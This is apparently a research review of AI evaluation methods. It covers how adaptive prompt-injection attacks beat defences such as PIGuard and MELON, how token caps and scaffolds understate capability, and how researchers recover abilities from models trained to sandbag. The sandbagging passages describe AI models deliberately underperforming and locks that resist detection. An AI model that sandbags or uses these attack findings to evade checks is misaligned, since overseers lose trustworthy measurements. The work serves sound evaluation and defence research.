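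The query counts are medians over the cases that the search solved, and all are above ten, so stopping after ten queries would have missed more than half of those successes in every row. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would gain more than one longer run. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with full information.

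People collectively did even better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of their scenarios were also given to the search. The static attack succeeded in none of the 29 and the search in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

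It is also much easier for attackers to have at least one person succeed than to succeed in a large share of attempts. A defence that counts as broken in an adaptive test may therefore still make an attacker work much harder. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Such figures are noisy, though, and in some other scenarios a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it, perhaps because different people were trying.

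### Separating adaptation from optimisation

A static set of attacks is usually both old and unoptimised. If an adaptive attack beats it, the improvement could come from adapting to the defence or from searching harder. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came close to separating the two in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They first optimised three kinds of automated attack against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, then replayed the resulting attacks against the same model with each of eight defences. They then optimised all three kinds again with each defence in place. The success rate was the share of unseen test conversations in which the best attack made the model leak a user's private data.

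The adaptive attack did as well as or better than the replayed one in 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defence. If adaptation made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a count of 16 or more would occur about 8% of the time. The count alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that adaptation adds much to an already optimised attack. It also covers only one scenario, in which the attacker tried to obtain a passport number through a calendar.

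Shi and colleagues suspect that the reversals have the same cause as the failures Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. The defence made the feedback noisy, so the search stalled, but an attack optimised on the undefended model still worked when they transferred it to the defended one.

The next version of Gemini gave a clearer example of what replayed attacks can miss. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, partly on attacks that had worked against earlier versions. The team then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and succeeded 18% of the time on the new one. New searches against Gemini 2.5 told a less comfortable story:

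| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, strongest attack | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, second attack | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, third attack | 98.6% | 0% |
| Email, strongest attack | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, second attack | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, third attack | 74.8% | 4.2% |

The training lowered the success rate by about 47 percentage points on average over the six rows. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and the strongest method's success rate barely fell in the calendar scenario. Finding that method took 2,160 queries. The researchers estimate that a highly successful attack on the faster version of Gemini 2.0 costs under $10. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. The 18% and the 94.6% come from different sets of scenarios, so the difference between them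 is only a rough comparison.

A simple warning not to reveal private information worked much better as a defence. It limited the strongest adaptive attack to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario, and to 6.2% when the team combined it with the training in Gemini 2.5. Its drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their private information with someone they trust.

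### The 2026 measurements

Studies from 2026 report smaller average gaps, partly because the researchers searched less. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the highest success rate any attack reached against each defence, then averaged these rates across defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

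The two averages come from different test cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40. They chose those 40 from what they call a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack, some of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested static and adaptive attacks on the same 389 cases, with ten defences and five models. The adaptive attacker searches for six rounds without knowing which defence is present, and learns only how often each attempt succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. Doubling the search to twelve rounds raised the PIGuard figure only to 30.8%.

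Adaptive attack success rates against the PIGuard filter vary widely with the model and the search. Nasr and colleagues reached between 49% and 71%, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues reached 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini but only 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly all their attacks even without a defence. The static rate was 0% or 1% in every case.

The most recent study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that use websites. The researchers built 180 malicious pages for each of two kinds of agent. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while a computer-use agent receives only the screenshot. The adaptive attacker could test at most ten versions of each page. The researchers then scored the chosen version in three new runs, so a lucky success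 during the search could not inflate the result.

| Defence and agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Rise in points | Rise as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser | 15.9% | 80.6% | 64.7 | 77% |
| SnapGuard, computer | 24.3% | 78.3% | 54.0 | 71% |
| In-Context Defense, computer | 36.9% | 69.8% | 32.9 | 52% |
| DeAction, computer | 60.9% | 88.3% | 27.4 | 70% |
| DeAction, browser | 70.4% | 74.1% | 3.7 | 13% |
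| WARD-0.8B, browser | 88.7% | 95.4% | 6.7 | 59% |
| Embedding-I, browser | 89.3% | 95.6% | 6.3 | 59% |

SnapGuard had the largest gap. It did well against the fixed attack partly by accident, because nearly all its alarms came from an image-complexity check that most of the fixed pages happened to trigger.

### Small and negative gaps

If s is the static success rate and a the adaptive one, the gap a − s can never exceed 100% − s. Most of the small gaps that Zhang and colleagues found are of this kind. The fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time, which left at most 13 points to gain. The last column of the table corrects for this by calculating

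(a − s) / (100% − s).

By that measure, WARD-0.8B lost more of its remaining protection with a 6.7-point rise than In-Context Defense did with a 32.9-point rise.

Even this overstates the effect on the weakest defences. Embedding-I raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so it blocked none of them, yet the success rate rose by 6.3 points. The search must have found pages better at misleading the agent itself. Some of the rise in the other rows probably has the same cause.

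DeAction on the browser agent is the real exception. It checks whether each action fits the user's task, and it kept blocking many attempts to make the agent grant permissions. But it also interrupted 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. On the computer-use agent, it raised only 5 false alarms in 60 runs, but the adaptive attack recovered most of what the defence had blocked.

The measured rise in success rate depends as much on the choice of fixed attack as on the choice of defence. Several of these defences cut the success rate to nearly 0% against an older set of pages that stated the malicious request openly. If Zhang and colleagues had used that set as their baseline, some of the smallest rises in their study would have been among the largest.

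Negative gaps come from the rules of the search. An attacker who tries something new can always go back to the old attack, so the success rate available to an adaptive attacker is at least

max(s, a),

and the true gap cannot be less than zero. Ma and colleagues nevertheless measured a lower adaptive rate in 13 of their 50 pairings of a defence and a model. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate fell from 54.5% to 36.2%. They had required the search to return a newly written attack and did not let it submit one of the existing attacks it started from, because they wanted to measure what new attacks add. Against a weak defence, the blunt standard attack often worked better than the subtler new ones. A security team should report the better of the two results for each target.

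The gap between static and adaptive success rates may also be small because few attacks of either kind can succeed. Four of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested restrict what an agent may do, regardless of any instructions in the text it reads. One of them, CaMeL, checks where the information behind each action came from. Static and adaptive attacks each succeeded against it in at most 1.8% of cases on all five models. However, GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without a defence. The same model completed 59.6% with ROPE, a newer defence of this type, which limited the success rate of adaptive attacks to 4.4%.

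*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a defence that combines both approaches. Fixed code outside the model decides which actions are allowed, and a separate process rewrites untrusted text to remove any instructions. The first part comes with a proof, and none of 12 attempts to trigger a forbidden action succeeded. The second part's effectiveness can only be measured, and it resisted 94% of attacks in the static test and 87% in the adaptive one.

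As attack success rates, those figures are 6% and 13%, so the rate roughly doubled. But the adaptive figure rests on 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, and 13% is only 4 of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 30%, which includes both no increase and an increase of more than 20 points. The result is encouraging, but the attacker had a budget of only ten in each scenario, and a larger search could change it.

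### Which defences researchers attack

No one tests a random sample of defences and reports every result. Researchers have reason to pick defences that look breakable, and successful attacks are easier to publish because they are more conclusive than failed ones.

An invented example shows how far this could distort an average. Suppose that adaptation adds 80 points against 40 defences out of 100, and 5 points against the other 60. The true average gap is 35 points. If researchers publish 90% of the large gaps and 20% of the small ones, readers see 36 large gaps and 12 small ones, and the published average is

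(36 × 80 + 12 × 5) / 48 ≈ 61 points.

Every published result in this example is correct, and the average is still far too high.

Athalye and colleagues came closest to avoiding the problem, because they tested all nine defences at one conference that met their criteria. They excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access to the network. They fully or partly broke seven of the nine. If those nine were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the share of breakable defences would run from about 40% to 97%.

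Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences before attacking them and reported all the results, so they did not leave out any failed attacks. But they chose defences to illustrate different ideas, and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. Their success against all thirteen is strong evidence that the designers' tests were too weak, but not an estimate of how many published defences would fail.

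The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are also a selected group. The researchers skipped defences, such as CaMeL, that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They also point out that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful.

Selection can also make defences look better than they are, because designers are more likely to publish a defence that passed their tests than one that failed. He and colleagues designed a defence and report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models, which matches seven and nine successes in 240 attempts if each attack ran on the same 40 cases. Shkolnikov also tested his own design. The designers of the thirteen defences that were broken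 in 2020 had all reported favourable results.

Zhang and colleagues show how easily a new defence can achieve a low attack success rate against fixed attacks. They retrained the detector WARD-2B on their own malicious pages, and the attack success rate on the browser agent fell from 87.0% to 0%. Both rates are for fixed pages that were not adapted to the retrained detector. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%.

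## How much ability do standard capability tests leave unmeasured?

In a capability test, the evaluator wants the model to succeed, and there are often no defences to overcome. The score can still be far too low because the test allows too few tokens or only one attempt, or because the tools or the prompt are poor. A model might also fail on purpose, but a weak test produces the same low score without any concealment. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded score and the score a stronger elicitation method obtains from the same model. Published gaps range from nothing measurable to 95 percentage points.

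### Two early cases

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit small programs generated with deliberate flaws. One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which an input too long for the memory set aside for it spills into the memory next to it. The model had to find an input that overwrote a particular number there with a suitable value. Success earned 1 point, and overwriting the memory with the wrong value earned half a point. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

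Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model received the program's code and had to reply immediately with the finished input. It could not reason first, run the program, or correct an input that nearly worked. Glazunov and Brand gave the models a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger, which shows what a program does with a given input. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

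| Model | Original setup, 1 attempt | Original setup, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

More attempts without tools would not have revealed what GPT-4 Turbo could do. Every success in the original setup earned only half the points, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. The debugger revealed more of the model's ability because it gave feedback on partial progress. Feedback of this kind also makes a backdoor trigger easier to find.

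The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls together. Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly because neither prompt mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability to exploit. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, the model's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but the model's ability doesn't explain the whole increase. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects memory errors more consistently, which alone doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. Some of the programs also had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. With that flaw removed, the best score was 0.55.

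Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed to improve substantially before they could help professional security researchers much. Meta's conclusion about the practical danger may therefore have been right, but a score of 5% was not good evidence for it. Stein-Perlman (2025) makes the same criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

Stein-Perlman also compares two results on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from the nonprofit evaluator METR. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's. Anthropic recorded 0.21 for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had previously obtained 0.51 with the same model. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test, so changing the evaluator made ten times as much difference as changing the model.

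That comparison is less reliable than the one for Meta's tests. Anthropic had modified the four tasks it used, and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Those differences, rather than better elicitation, may account for some of the 0.30. But Anthropic was using the test to check that its model could not greatly speed up AI research, and a model halfway to expert level is less reassuring than one a fifth of the way there.

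### One attempt or several

The calculation for rare failures also applies to successes. A model that solves a task with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k independent attempts. If p is 10% and k is 10, that chance is 65%. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow for several attempts.

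The formula can't be applied to an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each mixed task. Its average success rate for one attempt is then 50%, and the formula would give 99.9% for ten attempts. The true figure would be about 67%, because repetition helps only with the mixed third.

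Evaluators also have to decide which moment of an attempt to score. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model made a program more than seven times as fast, then broke it and finished with a slower program than it had started with. An evaluator who scores only the final state would record a failure and miss the earlier speedup, which scoring the best state during the run would capture.

### Why a token cap removes the longest tasks first

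An AI agent repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software that manages this loop and connects the model to its tools is called a scaffold. The model rereads its history at every step, so 100 steps with a history of 50,000 tokens use five million tokens. Evaluators cap the total to limit costs, and they count a run as a failure if it reaches the cap.

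METR's usual measure of an agent's ability is the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR pays people to do the tasks, runs the agent several times on each one, and fits a curve for the probability of success. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for a probability of 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is always shorter.

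A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people who set the human times were new to each project, so an experienced employee would often be faster. With the tasks METR was using in May 2026, its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

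Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour that a task would take a person. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it can finish a one-hour task but will fail every four-hour task, even if it would have solved them all without the cap. The cap removes successes only on long tasks, and those successes determine the time horizon.

Real agents behave roughly like this. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve each one. This minimum grows with the time a person needs for the task, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions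 for a week, but these figures rise faster than the fitted trend, so they are only a loose guide. Individual tasks also vary considerably around the trend.

### What AISI found at 50 million tokens

AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much ability their own caps left unmeasured. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each ran part of its private collection of cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the loop. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold condensed earlier history to let long runs continue.

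About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds 5.4 points. At that rate, adding another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

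Testing is expensive because evaluators run many tasks several times each. A single run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the cost of one run does not explain why evaluators use low caps.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This helps estimate what an attack would cost, but the resulting budget can be far too low to find the limit of a model's ability. In AISI's illustration, if every run used its whole budget, cost per success would be lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. An attacker who needs one particular target would be willing to pay more.

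AISI later estimated how the token cap affected time horizons on its cyber tasks, using the 80% horizon, which is stricter than the 50% horizon METR usually quotes. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If the tokens a task needs rise in proportion to the time it takes a human, a cap 20 times as high should let an agent finish tasks up to 20 times as long. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so a shortage of tokens explains only some of the failures on long tasks.

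The sevenfold rise may also overstate the effect of the cap. AISI calculated the capped result from the long runs, counting only successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens, and did not test the models separately under that limit. An agent that knew it had a small budget might have planned less and submitted an answer sooner.

The cap also changed the apparent speed of progress. AISI had earlier estimated, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the most recent year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month figure also held for that year, the steeper trend would mean a doubling every 2.9 months, or a seventeenfold increase over 12 months instead of a sixfold one. The trends diverge because newer models make better use of long runs,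 so a test with a fixed cap leaves more ability unmeasured with each generation.

AISI's longest test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an agent must break into and take over in 32 steps. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, though AISI's later estimate is about 20. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, which takes no technical skill, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. But even with 100 million tokens, no run completed more than 22 steps. A later model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was the first to finish the network. According to AISI, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a large budget was necessary, though not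 sufficient for the earlier models.

### Other subjects

Cyber tasks might be unusual, so a team mostly from AISI repeated the experiment in other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it kept repeating itself. A model got credit for a task if any of its answers was correct, except on the medical benchmark, where it was scored on its best answer.

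| Benchmark | Usual budget → new cap, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain per doubling | Gain from resubmitting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
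| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 14.2 |

On TerminalBench, the larger token budget added only 1.3 points, but it was less than one and a half times the usual budget. The gain per doubling, calculated here from the averages over all six models, was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. The total increase was small because evaluators already use a generous budget on TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, extra tokens barely raise scores.

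The average gains leave out large differences between models. On FrontierMath, which contributed only 12 tasks, the standard deviation is about as large as the gain. McFadyen and colleagues also used one simple scaffold throughout, so a better one might produce gains where theirs produced none.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at its last stretch. If y(B) is the score with budget B, they calculate

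(y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the number of points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the latest rate of improvement continued. They treat anything below one point as weak growth. By this test, all ten models that AISI had run on its collection of cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their scores there are lower bounds on what the models can do. A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, since a time limit or a poor scaffold can flatten one too.

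The same number of tokens can also be used for one long attempt or several short ones, and no single division works best for every task. Dividing the tokens among ten attempts raised the average success rate by 28 points on HealthBench and by 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the tokens were divided, because each attempt was then too short.

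### Small gaps and the ability to check an answer

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with specialised products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for programmers. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When it repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the time horizons, Claude Code beat the default scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

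Companies designed these products to work with a person who checks in periodically, and METR's tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. METR had also chosen its default scaffolds with some care, and in early measurements each of the two models seemed to do better with the scaffold METR had picked for it than with METR's other one. Meta's original setup, by contrast, did not let the model reason or run code. Even when two good setups score about the same, a third might do better than both.

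In the tests where extra tokens helped most, the agent could usually check whether its answer worked. For example, an agent attacking a simulated computer can check whether it got in. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten attempts, an agent that can recognise a success has a 65% chance of submitting one, while an agent that has to pick one of its ten answers blindly still has a 10% chance.

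HealthBench fits this explanation well. Graders score the model's answers against criteria written by doctors, which the model doesn't see, and the model has no tools for checking its advice. Extra tokens added almost nothing to the score. Resubmitting and making several attempts raised it considerably, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for the best answer. When they scored the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The models could produce better medical answers than they could identify. A doctor might be more able than a patient to pick out the good answer, so how much ability is left unmeasured depends partly on who uses the model.

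On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 8 points even without feedback, although the models had no tools there either. This looks like a counterexample, but the scoring rule probably explains part of the gain, since an agent that submits a dozen different answers gets credit if one is right, even if it doesn't know which. When the agents were told whether each answer was correct, resubmitting added 25 points instead of 9. Some of that gain may come from guessing until an answer is accepted. McFadyen and colleagues point out that such feedback is most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, as when running a program or verifying a formal proof.

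The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to explain, because agents can run the code they write. Their own checks may miss errors that the benchmark's scoring tests catch, since agents succeeded significantly more often when they were told the result. Without that feedback, only 8% of unsuccessful runs ended because the agent ran out of tokens. The other 92% ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger token budget would not have helped.

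Evaluators know least about models' ability at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Glazunov and Brand could allow 20 attempts at every task because a computer scored each one immediately. To try 20 versions of every evaluation design, METR's researchers would have to read and judge them all.

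## Can evaluators recover abilities that a model has been made to hide?

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to reveal it. Researchers can rule out a missing ability by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then testing which methods recover it. Because they know the ability is there, they can measure each method's recall, the probability that it finds an ability that is present. A method that recovers 15 of 20 hidden abilities has an estimated recall of 75%.

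Some methods recover only part of an ability. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure this with

R = (score after the search − score while hiding) / (full score − score while hiding).

If a model scores 20% while hiding an ability, 70% when it tries, and 60% after the search, then the search has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, so R = 0.8. Most of these models made to hide abilities stand in for models that sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could.

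### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built their planted models from a strong model and a much weaker one. For programming, the strong model had 7 billion weights and the weak one 1 billion. They fine-tuned the strong model on examples with weak answers to problems on their own and strong answers to problems accompanied by a secret password. The resulting password-locked model programs about as badly as the weak model unless the prompt contains the password. They did the same for mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

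On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer teaches the model more and is harder to memorise. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a working program shows in detail what a serious attempt looks like.

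Poor demonstrations limited how much of the hidden ability the researchers could recover, however many they used. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even correct demonstrations didn't fully recover the ability to explain code errors, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well. Demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed nearly all of the gap.

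For cases where nobody can write a good solution but a computer can grade one, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores of its own attempts. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved anything.

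Reinforcement learning, like a search for a backdoor trigger, needs some early success to build on. If 10% of a round's 640 attempts are correct, all or nearly all of the 64 answers selected for training will be correct. If 0.1% are correct, the average round contains less than one correct answer, and the model trains almost entirely on mistakes.

Recovery also spread to abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. In a model with both programming and mathematics locked, demonstrations of one usually recovered the other, even when each had its own password, although the models with several passwords were less well locked to begin with. On MMLU, the spread varied by subject. Fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective.

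### Locks that resist prompting and steering

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock in *The Elicitation Game*. They used circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's activations whenever the password is absent. (The name is unrelated to the search for circuits that explain how a network works.) They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (adjusting the activations) as ways to recover the hidden abilities.

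On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Which type of task is hardest to unlock therefore depends on the method. Multiple choice needed the most demonstrations in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, but prompting unlocked it even in the circuit-broken models, which were harder to unlock overall.

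Tan and colleagues offer an explanation for the failure of steering. They made 48 planted models from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using four kinds of lock. The first was an instruction to answer badly, and the second was a fine-tuned password lock. The third used reinforcement learning to make the model answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation. The fourth used circuit breaking. All the questions were multiple-choice science problems.

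In an ordinary lock, according to their account, the early layers of the network record the decision to underperform along a single direction in the activations, and a later layer reads it and settles on an answer. Tan and colleagues find this direction, v, by comparing the model's average activations when it answers honestly with its average activations when it hides the ability. If h is the list of activations at one layer and t is the average honest value along v, they replace h with

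h + (t − h·v)v, where v has length 1.

The edit sets one number in the model's activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly, and leaves the rest alone. It has to come after the network has finished recording the decision to hide the ability and before it determines the answer. A single edit at one layer recovered at least 70% of the ability in 28 of the 33 models without circuit breaking, and the median recovery was 96%. It failed on all 15 circuit-broken models, where the median was 2%. In those models, each affected layer changes the answer together with the signal to hide the ability, so there is no point between the two where an edit could be made.

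Replaying the activations that the password produces restored the full ability even in the circuit-broken models. Activations from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well, and those from the first part of the password recovered some of the ability. A partly correct guess can therefore make progress against these locks, unlike against the cryptographic backdoors that defeat every efficient search.

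Both of Tan and colleagues' methods require a condition in which the model is known to answer honestly. An evaluator who has the password does not need these methods, but one who only suspects that a model reacts to signs of testing could compare prompts with and without those signs. The edit worked in roughly this way on the models trained by reinforcement learning.

### An auditing game with harmless decoys

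These researchers all knew that their models were hiding something. A real evaluator doesn't know that, so a useful method must also avoid flagging honest models. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The blue team could compare them with a small model it knew was trustworthy. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

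The blue team judged a model correctly if it assigned at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagger, or at most 50% to a harmless model.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability, before training | Blue team's probability, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that underperforms only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
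| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a disguised copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In each phase it caught one of the two sandbaggers, but it wrongly flagged all three of the other models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and someone tossing a coin for each would get at most one right 19% of the time. The scoring rule also encouraged extreme probabilities. Still, after 160 hours the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

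Reading the models' answers had misled the blue team. The red team had trained Cedar to match the probabilities that a real weaker model assigns to each token, so Cedar's mistakes looked genuine. The blue team was suspicious of Yew because it expected a model of that size to do better, but Yew's mistakes were genuine. Yew was a copy of the trusted model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

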